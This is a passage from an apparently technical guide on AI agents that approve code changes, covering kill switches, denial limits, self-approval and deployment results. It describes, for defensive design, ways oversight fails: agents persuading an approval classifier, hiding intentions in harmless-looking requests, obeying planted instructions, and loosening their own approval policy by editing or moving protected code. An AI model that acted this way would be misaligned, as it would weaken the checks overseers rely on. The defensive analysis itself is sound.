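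A switch inside the company's program cannot stop someone who steals the agent's credentials and submits approvals directly. The company therefore also needs a way to remove the agent's permission to approve on the code-hosting platform.

### How long Anthropic's switch takes

Administrators can turn off Claude Code's auto mode for a whole organisation with a setting called disableAutoMode. Anthropic's *Managed settings* explains that settings of this kind override a developer's own. Changing the default mode to manual approval wouldn't be enough, because developers could switch back.

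A running session could keep auto mode for up to an hour after the setting changes, because Claude Code fetches central settings when it starts and then once an hour, according to Anthropic's *Server-managed settings*. In versions before 2.1.251, a running session kept auto mode until it ended. If a fetch fails, Claude Code keeps using the last settings it received. A company can block Claude Code from starting without fresh settings, but then nobody can start it when the settings server is unreachable.

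Only an organisation's owners can change these settings on Anthropic's servers. If no owner is on call, the company cannot use this switch quickly. It should give the owner role to someone on each shift, or at least make sure the on-call engineer can reach an owner at any hour.

Anthropic can also turn auto mode off from its own servers. A session that receives this instruction keeps auto mode off until the session ends, even if Anthropic turns it back on.

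Turning off auto mode can remove a safeguard as well as an agent. While auto mode is on, Claude Code suspends any rule so broad that it would let almost any command run without a check, such as one that allows every Python command. When auto mode is turned off, those rules apply again. Anthropic reported that about half of active command-line users had written a rule to allow some shell commands, and that many of these rules were this broad. For users with such broad rules, commands that the classifier would have checked could then run with no check at all. An administrator who turns off auto mode should therefore also use managed settings to make Claude Code ignore users' own permission rules and to block the mode that skips permission checks.

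### How much to turn off

People will hesitate to use a switch that can only stop everything, so it helps to have narrower switches for a single source of changes, such as one bot, and for a single repository.

Meta can pause RADAR for a particular use case after a safety incident, according to Adams and colleagues, and each organisation within the company can choose which automated sources to allow. Meta also keeps a permanent denylist of runbooks. It excludes any others with certain words in their names, such as "test", so that bots don't alter the testing system without human oversight. Even if nobody adds a runbook to the denylist after an incident, it should stay excluded for about two months, because eligible runbooks must have had no incidents in the last 60 days.

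When the team knows where the fault is, the narrowest switch that covers it is usually best. If one runbook starts deleting code that is still in use, pausing that runbook is enough. If the agent has approved a dangerous change because its new prompt is wrong, the fault affects every source and repository, so a switch for only one of them is too narrow. A team that isn't sure where the fault is should stop everything, then restore the parts it can confirm are unaffected.

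### What should trigger a shutdown

Software can act on a measurement faster than a person can. A suspicion or a report from a customer usually needs a person to judge it. The conditions below are invented examples:

| Trigger | Condition | Who stops the agent | What to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sustained delay | half of reviews take over 15 minutes, for half an hour | software | everything that uses the slow model |
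| Errors | over 20% of reviews give no valid verdict, for 10 minutes | software | everything that uses the failing model |
| Reverts | a source or repository breaks its stopping limit | software | that source or repository |
| Unexplained approvals | one approval has no matching review in the log | software | everything |
| Production incident | the suspects include a change the agent approved | software first, then a person | the source first, more if a person decides so |
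| Suspected compromise | someone reports a stolen key or planted instructions | a person | everything |

The rule for unexplained approvals comes from Knight's experience. The SEC criticised the company for not comparing the orders leaving its router with those entering it. That comparison would have shown the fault quickly, because 212 orders went in and millions came out. Likewise, an approving agent should never submit more approvals than it has carried out reviews.

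Finding which change caused an incident can take hours. Adams and colleagues note that this is especially hard when several changes merge close together. It's safer to pause every source of a suspected change than to wait for a definite answer.

Shutting the agent down by mistake creates fairly little extra work. At 400 pull requests a week, with 58% going through the agent, half a day without it sends about 23 more to human reviewers. At 20 minutes each, they take around eight hours to review. Anyone on call should therefore be able to stop the agent on suspicion, without asking a manager or proving that something is wrong.

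Once a kill switch has removed the agent's authority, only a person should restore it, even if software triggered the switch. A circuit breaker instead resumes requests automatically when the model recovers, which is fine for short outages.

### Automatic stops after repeated denials

When an agent approves commands, another automatic stop applies to the agent requesting them. If that agent keeps requesting things it shouldn't have, it may be following instructions that somebody planted in a file it read, or it may be pursuing its task too aggressively. Anthropic describes its limit on such requests as a backstop against both.

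Claude Code's limit is 3 denials in a row or 20 in total, and Codex's is 3 in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews. In both, an approval resets the count of consecutive denials. The limits of 20 in total and 10 in 50 can catch an agent that mixes forbidden requests with harmless ones. If the reviewer denied every tenth request, Codex would count only 5 denials in any 50 reviews and never interrupt the agent, while Claude Code would reach its limit of 20 after 200 reviews.

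Ordinary mistakes by the classifier should rarely trigger these limits. In Anthropic's own traffic, auto mode blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. At that rate, 20 needless blocks would take about 5,000 actions. But needless blocks can cluster. Anthropic says that repeated blocks usually mean the classifier lacks information about the company's systems, for example that a particular server belongs to the company.

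When Claude Code reaches its limit, it pauses auto mode and asks the user about the blocked action. If the user approves the action, auto mode resumes. Approval is a weak condition for a restart, since users approve 97% of permission prompts.

If no user is present, Claude Code has nobody to ask. Anthropic's original account of auto mode said that Claude Code ended such a run, but the current documentation says that it refuses the action and lets Claude keep working. The agent can then keep making requests, and the classifier may wrongly allow one. A company that leaves agents unattended can use a hook to record each denial and end the job after a fixed number.

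None of these limits would catch an approving agent that had begun to approve everything, because there would be no denials to count. A company still needs a separate switch for that agent.

### A shutdown from start to finish

Suppose a company with 40 pull requests an hour updates its agent's prompt at 10:00. At 14:00 an engineer notices that the agent has approved a change to login permissions, which the rules reserve for people. The agent approves 40% of pull requests, so it has given about 64 approvals since the update. Tests take another half hour after each approval, so about 8 of the 64 haven't merged yet. The on-call engineer should then act in this order:

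1. Turn off new approvals. From this moment, the program sends every case to a person.
2. Cancel the reviews in progress, of which there are about three. They can no longer lead to an approval if the program checks the switch properly, but cancelling them saves money and guards against a fault in that check.
3. Turn off automatic merging for the 8 approved pull requests that haven't merged. Otherwise they will merge as their tests finish, although the agent is off.
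4. Decide whether to withdraw the agent's approvals of those 8.
5. Assign human reviewers to the 8, if they need them, and to everything else that was waiting for the agent.
6. List the 56 changes that have already merged, with the riskiest first, and have people inspect them again.

The decision in step 4 depends on the reason for the shutdown. If the model was merely slow, its earlier approvals are still sound and can stand. In this example the prompt is suspect, so the company should withdraw every approval given since 10:00. If an attacker may have controlled the agent, the company should withdraw every approval given since the last time it knows the agent was safe, which could be days earlier.

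A shutdown tool could withdraw many approvals at once with the command that Cloudflare's system uses to withdraw a single one. The team should check which account the tool uses, because a tool that relies on the agent's own credentials can't withdraw anything once someone revokes them. Revoking the credentials may not cancel approvals the agent has already given.

If the agent's verdict is a required check, a colleague's approval won't replace it. In step 5, the company therefore has to require a human approval before it lifts that check. If it lifts the check first, pull requests could merge with no review.

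Reverting all 56 merged changes immediately could break any later changes that depend on them, and Knight's attempt to undo its update made its losses worse. Inspecting all 56 takes about 19 hours of work, at 20 minutes each. If several people start with the riskiest, they can check the changes to logins and payments that afternoon and revert only the bad ones.

### Who reviews the 232 pull requests?

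Vercel reports that its agent handles 58% of a little over 400 pull requests a week. If the company turned it off for a week, about 232 pull requests would return to human reviewers. At 20 minutes each, reviewing them would take about 77 hours, or a full-time week for two people.

Vercel's figures imply that about 30 people share the reviewing, because each handled 13 pull requests a week when people reviewed all 400. Each of them would have to spend about two and a half more hours on reviews. If the agent had been faulty for three days before anyone noticed, they would also have to recheck about 140 earlier approvals. That would take 46 hours between them, bringing the extra work in the first week to around four hours per person.

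The extra review work seems manageable, but some of it would arrive outside working hours. Since Vercel's agent began approving changes, the busiest time for merging has moved from mid-afternoon to between 6 and 10 p.m., and more merges happen at weekends. Without the agent, many of those pull requests would wait until the next working day. If reviewers could find only half the extra time needed, the backlog would grow by more than 100 pull requests a week.

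The pull requests that return to human reviewers are mostly low-risk, so many can wait. A company could review urgent fixes and changes that block other people's work first, and leave documentation and tidying until the agent is back.

Turning off all of RADAR would be a much larger problem. On a day with 25,000 pull requests, RADAR would normally approve 60% of them, so a shutdown would leave about 15,000 for people to review, which would take 5,000 hours. Meta couldn't realistically find enough reviewers at short notice. But bots write many of these changes, and Meta could pause the bots too, since work such as removing dead code can wait another week.

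A company should therefore check its human reviewing capacity whenever it gives the agent more authority. If 30 reviewers can each spare three hours a week, they can take back about 270 pull requests a week. Once the agent handles more than that, turning it off for long will create a backlog, and people will be under pressure to turn the agent back on before they have fixed it.

### Drills and restarts

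A team that has never used its kill switch doesn't know whether it works. The team can test it by turning the agent off for an hour on an ordinary working day and measuring how long the agent keeps approving pull requests. The drill should also show whether the person on call had permission to use the switch, whether automatic merges stopped, and whether waiting pull requests reached a reviewer. Claude Code has a diagnostic command that shows whether a computer has received the central settings.

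Some drills should take place at night or on a weekend, with the people who would be on duty then. A drill that the agent's developers run during working hours mostly tests whether they know their own system.

The drill itself can cause harm if the team doesn't restore everything properly. In October 2011, ten months before its much larger loss, Knight used test data in a weekend disaster drill. One of its trading desks was still using that data to quote prices on Monday morning, and the company lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight then added a test data check to its checklist for such drills. The SEC criticised this response as too narrow because Knight didn't ask whether other systems could send mistaken orders for other reasons.

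The evidence required to restart the agent depends on why the team shut it down. After an outage, a few successful reviews are enough. If the cause was a run of reverts that turned out to be chance, the agent can return the same day. If the agent's judgement was at fault, the team should find and fix the cause, add the missed cases to the back-test and finish inspecting the earlier approvals before restarting it.

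The switch removes only the agent's power to approve, so the corrected version can run in shadow mode while people do the reviewing. It can then start approving changes again in one repository or for a small class of changes, before its full approval power is restored. Vercel's three phases of silent labels, visible labels and real approvals would work here too, though each could be much shorter than the first time.

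A named person should authorise the restart and record the reason. Preferably this isn't someone whose own pull requests are stuck in the backlog.

### When the emergency route becomes the usual one

During a shutdown, people with urgent fixes will ask to merge without waiting for a reviewer. Some of these requests will be justified, so the company needs an emergency bypass. But people may keep using the bypass after the agent is turned back on, once they find it's quicker than the normal process.

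Something similar has happened with permission prompts. Claude Code's mode for skipping them is meant for isolated environments, where a bad command can't damage anything important. Yet Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive sessions start in that mode, though the figure doesn't show how many of those sessions were properly isolated. It also reports that the payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode because tiresome prompts were leading its engineers to skip the checks entirely.

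OpenAI has a much narrower override for Codex. A user can approve one denied action for one retry. The approval doesn't cover similar actions later, and the retry still goes through Auto-review, which can deny it again if the policy doesn't allow users to override that kind of denial.

An emergency bypass for pull requests should be just as narrow, covering one version of one change. Like Cloudflare's override, it should require a stated reason and a later check. If one team accounts for most of the uses, that team probably has a slow reviewer or a badly written rule, and the company should fix that before tightening the bypass.

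## Why an agent should not approve its own changes

An emergency bypass lets one urgent change merge without a second reviewer. An agent that could approve its own changes would have that bypass for every change. "Its own" can mean four things, so a company that forbids self-approval in one sense may still allow it in another.

### Four meanings of "its own"

Suppose a coding agent at the online shop opens a pull request, and an approving agent has to decide on it. The approval could amount to self-approval for any of these reasons:

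| What makes the change "its own" | Example | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Same conversation | The agent finishes the change, then decides in the same session whether to approve it | It is committed to finishing the task |
| Same model | A new session of the same model reviews the change without seeing the earlier conversation | Both sessions misunderstand the same thing |
| Same vendor or operator | Different models write and review the change, but one company supplies or runs both | One stolen key or bad setting can control both |
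| The reviewer's own rules | The change edits the approving agent's prompt, policy or permissions | One approval weakens every later review |

An agent can follow one of these rules and break another. Suppose Claude rewrites the prompt of an approving agent that runs on GPT, and that agent approves the change. The writer and the reviewer are different models in different sessions, but the reviewer has still approved a change to itself.

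Using different models doesn't provide an accountable second person either. A colleague who approves a change can explain the decision later and has a reason to be careful, because their name is on the record. If one agent writes a change and another approves it, the company has to decide in advance who will answer for the result.

### Reviewing in the same conversation

Models judge their own work less well in the conversation where they produced it. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had ten models rate software patches and other actions under two conditions. In the first, the model rated the patch in the conversation where it had produced it, either in the same response or one turn later. In the second, the model rated the patch in a new conversation that presented it as supplied by a user.

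When GPT-5 rated its own patches in a new conversation, it scored 0.99 at separating correct patches from faulty ones, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The score fell to 0.92 when it rated a patch one turn after writing it, and to 0.89 when it did so in the same response. Its ratings rose most for faulty patches, the ones a reviewer needs to stop.

The researchers also planted comments in some code that told the model to write something insecure. They kept the patches where the model obeyed and asked it whether to approve them. In one setting, the model was five times as likely to approve a patch when it reviewed its own work in the same conversation.

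The bias appeared when the patch was in the conversation as the model's own earlier output, and more reasoning didn't consistently reduce it. Telling a model in a new conversation that it had written the patch made little difference.

A team should therefore test a reviewer on patches from its own model as well as from other models. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.99 on GPT-5's patches even in the self-review format, so a test that used only other models' patches would have missed the problem. The tasks were simple and the models date from 2024 and 2025, so the effect may be larger or smaller in today's agents. Khullar and colleagues consider starting a new session for the review a relatively easy way to avoid the bias.

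### A new session of the same model

It's less clear how much a new session helps a model find errors. In an experiment in *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026), Claude Opus 4.6 produced 30 pieces of work, a third of them code, and separate sessions planted five errors in each. The same model then did 360 reviews under four conditions.

Song scored the reviews using F1, which is high only if a review finds many of the planted errors and reports few other problems. Reviews in new sessions scored 28.6%, compared with 27.1% for a single review in the original session and 21.7% for a second review in that session. The gap between 28.6% and 27.1% could easily be chance. The first version of the paper reported that new sessions had a clear advantage over a single self-review, but Song withdrew that conclusion after finding that one run's records might not be genuine model output.

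The experiment may understate the benefit of a new session because the model was reviewing errors planted by separate sessions, not mistakes it had made while working on the task.

Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, ran a much larger test using real mistakes made by models. Ten models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, each reviewed the same 2,180 pieces of code, half of them faulty. Each faulty piece was paired with a correct one that the same model had written for the same request in another attempt. The reviewers worked in fresh containers and could write and run tests, but they weren't told who had written the code.

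The three GPT reviewers accepted 68–82% of their own faulty code but 37–52% of other models'. Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 91% of its own and 75% of others'. Four of the ten models showed no clear difference between how often they accepted their own faulty code and how often they accepted others'.

The GPT reviewers were also more lenient with their own correct code, rejecting 14–34% of it compared with 45–61% of other models' correct code. So if a GPT reviewer checked another model's code instead of its own, it would probably approve fewer faulty changes but needlessly escalate many more correct ones.

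Even a reviewer that had no part in writing the code can miss a lot. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) took 90 patches that various agents had written for Django, a web framework. All passed the usual tests, but 55 were wrong by a stricter standard. Three Claude 5.5 models each reviewed every patch at low, medium and high effort in fresh containers, 810 reviews in total.

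Opus 5.5 accepted 67% of the wrong patches at low effort and 45% at high effort. No model accepted less than 45% at any setting. The reviewers rarely objected to correct patches, raising 27 false alarms in 315 reviews.

Both studies used code that was hard to judge, because its author had considered it finished or it had already passed tests, so the miss rates don't apply to ordinary pull requests. For 32 of the 55 wrong patches, it's also debatable whether the original request required the behaviour that the stricter tests check.

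### When a second model helps

Review by a different model does not always beat review by a new session of the same model, though it should help if the two models make different mistakes. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, gave the same 30 pieces of work to GPT-5.4 and two Gemini models, bringing the total to 900 reviews. GPT-5.4 scored 32.3%, not significantly better than the 28.6% for a new Claude session. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, scored 24%, below Claude's single review of its own work in the original session.

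One new Claude session and one GPT-5.4 review together found 56.7% of the planted errors, while two new Claude sessions found 42.7%. But two GPT-5.4 reviews found about 52%, which wasn't significantly worse than the mixed pair, so GPT-5.4 may have been the better reviewer. The figures are approximate because software matched the findings to the planted errors, and Song didn't check the matches by hand.

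To benefit from both reviewers, a company would have to require both to approve. This reduces false approvals but adds needless escalations. If each reviewer independently escalates 10% of good changes, only 81% get both approvals.

Rewind tried making GitHub's Copilot a required second check. North reports that Copilot held up good changes with standard messages saying it couldn't review them, so Rewind now treats Copilot's comments only as advice.

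A second model can also make the code worse. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, tried every pairing of Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 on 116 programming problems. The reviewer read the writer's program without running it, then handed in a final version. The table gives the share of final programs that passed hidden tests:

| Writer | No review | Claude Opus 4.7 reviews | GPT-5.5 reviews |
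|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

When GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's programs, it repaired 3 that had failed but broke 13 that had worked. The reviewer always had to submit a complete program, so it had many chances to replace working code. An approving agent that only gives a verdict can't replace code itself, though a wrong objection might lead the writing agent to break something. On these problems, the second model's skill seems to have mattered more than whether it differed from the model that wrote the code.

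Cuadron and Gupta found no model reliable enough to decide which changes to accept. The best reviewer, Claude Opus 5.5, rejected the faulty version and accepted the correct one in only 19% of pairs. Feedback from hidden tests did help. In the main part of the study, agents completed 51% of the chains of 20 requests, in which each request built on the code from earlier ones. They completed 59% when a message told them each time they had failed the hidden tests and gave them one chance to repair the code. A company choosing between a second model and better tests should probably start with tests that the writing agent can't see or edit.

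### Is the model favouring itself?

A model may approve its own faulty code because it finds the problem hard, rather than because it favours itself. The same difficulty could explain why it wrote faulty code. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) tested this explanation on four earlier studies.

In those studies, a model chose between its own answer and another one, and votes for its own worse answers were treated as evidence of self-preference. Roytburg and colleagues replaced the model's worse answer with another model's equally poor answer to the same question. If the model chose that answer just as often, its original votes showed poor judgement rather than self-preference.

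In one test, a small Llama model favoured its own worse answers 39% of the time. After the researchers subtracted its votes for other models' worse answers, only about 7 percentage points remained. With this correction, about half of the results across the four studies were no longer statistically significant. The paper's abstract and main text explain its headline figure of 89.6% differently, so the number of results that stayed significant is a safer guide.

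Most of these judges were small or older models, and they compared two answers instead of approving code. Cuadron and Gupta's test partly avoids the problem because it compares how a reviewer treats its own faulty code and other models' faulty code. But the reviewer's own faulty code comes from requests it found hard, while some of the other models' faulty code may come from requests the reviewer would have got right.

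A faulty change does the same damage whether the reviewer favoured its own work or failed to understand the problem, but the remedies differ. Hiding the author's identity might reduce favouritism, but if the problem is too hard for the reviewer, the company needs a more capable one or a better test.

### Keeping the worker's arguments away from the reviewer

Companies whose agents approve commands have another reason to separate the approving agent from the working agent. According to Trębacz and colleagues, OpenAI optimises the working agent to complete the user's task, so it is under pressure to treat an approval step as an obstacle. Auto-review only decides whether the action should run. Because it is a separate model call, OpenAI can also test and improve the approval policy more easily.

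Auto-review still depends on the working agent's request. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model hiding its intentions could write a harmless-looking request, or do damage inside the sandbox, where Auto-review doesn't check its actions. Testers also found ways to mislead Auto-review into approving commands.

To limit the working agent's influence on auto mode's classifier, Anthropic shows it the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's own text. Otherwise the agent might persuade the classifier that, for example, the user had already given implicit approval. The classifier also doesn't see the files and web pages the agent has read, because an attacker could plant instructions in them.

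Anthropic tested two other versions of the classifier. When it also received the agent's messages and the results of the agent's commands, it became worse at catching overeager actions. When it received only the commands, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for. In the version Anthropic chose, if the agent tries to cancel "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked it up or invented it.

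Handing work from one agent to another requires similar care. The second agent receives its instructions as a user message, so they look as though a user had authorised them. Anthropic therefore checks the task when the first agent hands it over.

A pull request's description can also influence the reviewer, especially if a coding agent wrote it. Hiding the description completely would rule out useful checks like the one at Intercom, where a reviewing agent looks for differences between the description and the code. A company could instead have the approving agent record a verdict based on the code and the original human request before it sees the description. After reading the description, the agent could change its verdict from approve to escalate, but not from escalate to approve.

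### Agent-written code that only agents review

Meta and Intercom both merge code that an agent wrote and only agents reviewed. Intercom merged 497 such pull requests, with code written by Claude, in the first four weeks of its wider rollout. This is a serious objection to a broad ban on self-approval. Agents drive nearly all of Intercom's pull requests, so if agents couldn't approve agent-written code, an approving agent there would have little it could approve.

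Neither company has the session that wrote a change approve it. Intercom divides the review among agents that each have one job, and Meta's RADAR is a separate system from RACER, which writes many of the changes. But each company runs both the writer and the reviewer, so neither meets a rule that the two must have different operators. Intercom doesn't say whether its reviewing agents use the same model as the writer.

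Both companies give people some control over the reviewer's rules and the systems around it. Intercom's engineers write and refine the guidance that its reviewing agents apply, and Meta doesn't let bots alter its testing system unsupervised. These protections are only partial because an engineer may use an agent to draft new guidance, so the company also needs a rule about who approves that guidance.

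These examples suggest that a company can let its own agents write and review low-risk changes if it has other safeguards. RADAR admits only certain changes, and people have time to reject a bot's change before it merges. At Intercom, any engineer can ask for a human review, and the person who ships a change must watch it in production and remains accountable for it.

Rewind and Ona require more human involvement. At Rewind, the approving agent may review another agent's pull request, but a person has to merge it and becomes accountable for it. At Ona, a person merges every pull request, whoever wrote it.

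Requiring a person to merge an agent's change doesn't amount to a second review, because merging takes one click. The person who merges may be the developer who gave the coding agent the task, and may not have read the result. The requirement still prevents agents from writing and merging code overnight without anyone knowing, and it records who merged the change. A company that wants more protection could require someone other than that developer to merge.

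### Do audits require a second human?

Companies also separate writing changes from approving them to satisfy auditors. SOC 2 is a common type of audit report on how a company protects its customers' data, including how it approves software changes. ISO 27001 is an international standard for information security.

Opinions differ on whether SOC 2 requires a second human. One reader of PostHog's article about its approving agent commented that at least two humans must be involved in delivering code, but didn't cite a rule or an auditor.

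Rewind considers one human enough for agent-written changes. North considers it unacceptable for an AI to write, review and ship a change with no human checkpoint, and lists the human merge as the control that meets SOC 2's separation-of-duties requirement. Stark, at Ona, describes the merge as the approval that SOC 2 auditors can trace.

Intercom takes the most permissive position. Before expanding its automated review system, it worked with its auditors, Schellman, to confirm that the reviews and their records met SOC 2, ISO 27001 and other standards. Intercom argues that auditors see the same evidence, including the review comments, the decision and the test results, whether a human or an AI approved the change.

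This is evidence against a general two-human rule, though it comes from Intercom, not Schellman. SOC 2 largely lets a company define its own controls, and auditors then check whether it follows them. If a company's written policy requires another engineer to review every change, letting an agent approve one instead breaks that policy, even if SOC 2 allows it. The company should revise the policy and discuss it with its auditor before the agent's approvals count. Other rules may be stricter, and Meta excludes code covered by the Sarbanes-Oxley Act from RADAR.

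Rewind involved its compliance lead from the start and listed thirteen ways the system could fail, including stolen credentials, tampering with the policy file and a model upgrade that made the agent's judgement worse. Rewind rated the remaining risk of each as low or minimal. An outside auditor might rate them differently, but another company could use the list as a starting point.

### Accounts, permissions and late edits

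A code-hosting platform can enforce some of this separation. According to GitHub's *Approving a pull request with required reviews*, authors can't approve their own pull requests. If Copilot wrote the pull request, the person who assigned the task can't approve it either. Otherwise, a developer could have Copilot write the code and then approve it as if they were an independent reviewer.

GitHub's ban on approving your own pull request also applies to bots. GitHub identifies many bots by an "App", a registered identity with its own permissions. *Pull Request Auto-Review* (Osterman, 2026) explains that GitHub rejects a review bot's approval if the same App opened the pull request.

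But this check only compares identities. If a company registers one App for its coding agent and another for its approving agent, the check won't detect that both use the same model. The separation also fails if the coding agent can read the approving agent's key. Each agent should therefore have its own credentials. The coding agent shouldn't have permission to approve changes, and the approving agent shouldn't have permission to edit code.

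An attacker can get around the ban with GitHub Actions, which runs scripts automatically. OpenSSF, an open-source security foundation, warns that an attacker could write a script that approves the attacker's own pull request, then merge the request unnoticed. GitHub (2022) added a setting that prevents Actions from approving pull requests, but initially left these approvals allowed so that existing scripts would keep working. A company should check whether its own repositories allow them.

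GitHub's current documentation is also inconsistent about whether Copilot's reviews count toward review requirements. Its guide to required reviews says they don't, but since September 2026 administrators have been able to make Copilot's approvals count. The guide probably describes the default.

Cancelling approvals when somebody edits the code also guards against deliberate abuse. OpenSSF's *Default Branch Should Require New Code Changes After Approval To Be Re-Approved* describes an attacker who waits for approval and adds dangerous code just before the merge. GitHub can also require someone other than the person who made the latest edit to approve it.

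The rule about the latest edit matters if a reviewing agent can change code. Suppose the agent finds a bug, fixes it on the author's branch and approves the result. It has then approved its own edit, even though it didn't open the pull request. Requiring someone else to approve the latest edit would prevent this. The team can also cancel old approvals, which GitHub considers the safer protection against unapproved additions.

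Tools that merge pull requests for a team also have to respect these settings. Mergify's merging tool now applies the rule about the latest edit automatically, according to the company's *Merge protections honor GitHub's "require approval of most recent push"* (2026).

### Who may change the reviewer

A rule that stops an account from approving its own changes doesn't protect the approving agent's settings, because a different agent or person may write the change to them. The company needs a named human owner for everything that determines the agent's decisions, including its prompt and policy, the model version, the program that applies the rules and the saved test cases.

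Rewind keeps its policy in a file with designated human owners. The agent can comment on changes to its prompt or policy, but a person has to review them before they merge. The policy also requires a human for any change that affects who may approve future changes. Stark reports that Ona requires a named executive to approve such changes. Anthropic's auto mode, which applies to commands, blocks an agent by default from changing its own permission settings.

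The list of file owners also needs protection. Osterman says a team must add his company's review bot to this list before the bot's approvals can count toward GitHub's requirements. A careless entry that made the bot an owner of the whole repository would also make it an owner of its own policy.

To see how an agent could loosen its own rules without anyone intending it, suppose the online shop's policy sends all changes in its payments folder to a human. Last month there were 50, of which 40 changed only the wording of receipts, 5 changed refunds and 5 changed how the shop charges cards. The shop asks a coding agent to reduce needless escalations, and the agent proposes this edit to the policy:

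```
 always_require_human:
   - login/
-  - payments/
+  - payments/refunds/
```

The edit is small, has a sensible explanation and touches no login or payment code. If the policy file isn't itself on the protected list, the approving agent could treat the edit as routine configuration and approve it. From then on, the agent could approve changes to how the shop charges cards.

Separate accounts wouldn't prevent this, because one agent wrote the edit and another approved it. A person who had to merge it might notice the problem, but only by reading it closely.

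If the policy file is on the protected list, the edit goes to the policy's owner. The owner can apply the old and new rules to last month's pull requests and see that 45 payment changes would no longer go to a human automatically, including the 5 that affected card charges. An exception only for receipt wording would remove the 40 needless escalations and keep human review for the other 10.

The program that applies the policy must read it from the main copy of the code. If it used the version in the pull request, an edit that removed the policy file from the protected list would take effect before anyone had approved it.

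A coding agent can also weaken the policy without editing it. Suppose it moves the card-charging code from the payments folder to one called "shared" while tidying up. The policy still protects the payments folder, but it no longer covers that code. To prevent this, the program should check both the old and new locations of every file and escalate any move out of a protected folder. The policy's owner can then protect the new location before the move merges.

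## What live deployments have shown

Companies that let agents approve pull requests report much shorter waits and few failures. The table summarises the five most detailed accounts, which come from Meta (Adams and colleagues), Vercel, Intercom, Customer.io (Bates) and Ona (Stark).

| Company | Scale | Compared with | Safety | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 535,290 changes reviewed, 331,720 merged | all other changes | one third the revert rate, one fiftieth the incident rate | median review time 35% lower |
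| Vercel | 671 low-risk changes with no human review | 513 low-risk changes that a human reviewed | 0 reverts against 2 | median merge time 0.5 hours against 2.3 |
| Intercom | pilot of just over 100 changes, now over 19% of all changes | human approval, for speed only | 0 reverts in the pilot | approval 6 to 16 times faster in the pilot (75th percentile) |
| Customer.io | over 500 approvals in three months | all changes before the rollout, for speed only | no production incidents | median merge time 33 minutes against 3.5 hours |
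| Ona | 4,149 human-written changes merged in four weeks | the previous four weeks | no figures published | median first approval 3.8 minutes against 2 hours 49 minutes |

All five accounts come from the companies themselves, and Ona sells the review tool it describes. North reports no reverts or incidents linked to Rewind's agent, but that report covers only one week of live approvals.

### Meta's half a million changes

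Meta has by far the most data, enough that chance can't explain gaps as large as the ones it reports. But Adams and colleagues give only ratios, not the revert and incident rates. In Meta's data from the early risk score, about 1 change in 600 caused an incident. If other changes still cause incidents at that rate, RADAR's rate would be one fiftieth of it, or 1 in 30,000. That is about 18 incidents among all the changes RADAR has reviewed.

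According to a footnote in the paper, experts examined every incident by hand. The wording is ambiguous but seems to mean that a human reviewer wouldn't have caught any of them. If so, this finding is more relevant than the ratios, because it concerns how the same changes would have fared with a different reviewer. But it is Meta's own judgement, made after the incidents.

The ratios cover all the changes RADAR reviewed, including about 204,000 that it didn't merge. Some of those went to human reviewers, and others may never have been merged, in which case nobody could have reverted them. In the worst case, every revert and incident came from the 331,720 changes that RADAR merged. Its revert and incident rates would then be about 1.6 times as high, putting the revert rate at just over half that of other changes and the incident rate at about one thirtieth.

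Adams and colleagues also report that RADAR reduced the median time to close a pull request by "over 330%". This can't be literally true, because a 100% reduction would bring the time to zero. They may mean that human-reviewed changes took 330% longer (4.3 times as long), which would make RADAR's reduction about 77%, or that those changes took 3.3 times as long, which would make it about 70%. The paper doesn't give the times needed to check. The 35% fall in review time is possible, but Adams and colleagues don't publish the full model behind their speed estimates.

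### Would these changes have been safe anyway?

RADAR receives the changes that Meta already considers safest, so these changes should cause fewer incidents whoever reviews them. In an example from Adams and colleagues, the 10% of changes that a risk score flags might include 60% of the changes that cause incidents.

Suppose there are 100,000 changes, and 100 of them would cause an incident. The score flags 10,000 changes, which include 60 of the bad ones, or 1 in 167. The other 90,000 include 40 bad ones, or 1 in 2,250. The flagged changes therefore have 13.5 times the incident rate of the rest before any reviewer has looked at them:

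(60 / 10,000) / (40 / 90,000) = 13.5

Suppose human reviewers review the flagged changes and stop half of the bad ones, while an agent approves the rest without reading them. The changes the agent approved would still cause incidents at less than a sixth of the rate of the human-reviewed changes.

RADAR uses several different cut-offs, so the 13.5 isn't an estimate for it. But RADAR has other filters, such as those that exclude financial code and runbooks with a recent incident. If a score like this one accounted for a factor of 13.5, the other filters would need to contribute only a further factor of 3.7 to reach 50. Selection quite possibly explains most of the gap in incidents. The much smaller gap in reverts fits this explanation, since Meta trains the score mainly to predict incidents.

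Giving easy changes to an agent also makes the human reviewers' record look worse. Suppose developers revert 1 of a company's 500 easy changes and 15 of its 500 hard ones, or 1.6% overall. If an agent takes over all the easy changes and the same 16 are reverted, the changes are no safer than before, but the revert rate for human-reviewed changes rises from 1.6% to 3%, while the agent's rate is 0.2%.

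Comparing the rate across all changes before and after the rollout would avoid this problem, but Meta doesn't publish that rate. A better test would be to send a random 1% of the changes RADAR would approve to human reviewers instead. On a day when RADAR reviews 25,000 changes and approves about 60% of them, that would be 150 changes, enough to compare revert rates fairly soon. Comparing incident rates would take far longer, because at 1 incident per 30,000 changes, a sample of 150 a day would produce about one every 200 days.

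### Vercel's comparison group

Vercel's comparison is fairer because its classifier had labelled every change in both groups LOW. Developers reverted none of the 671 changes that skipped human review and 2 (0.39%) of the 513 that humans reviewed.

Vercel gives a 95% upper bound of 0.6% on the true revert rate for the unreviewed changes, below its 1% threshold. It used the Wilson interval, a formula suited to small counts, which here gives a slightly higher bound than the rule of three. The same formula gives a range of 0.1% to 1.4% for the reviewed changes.

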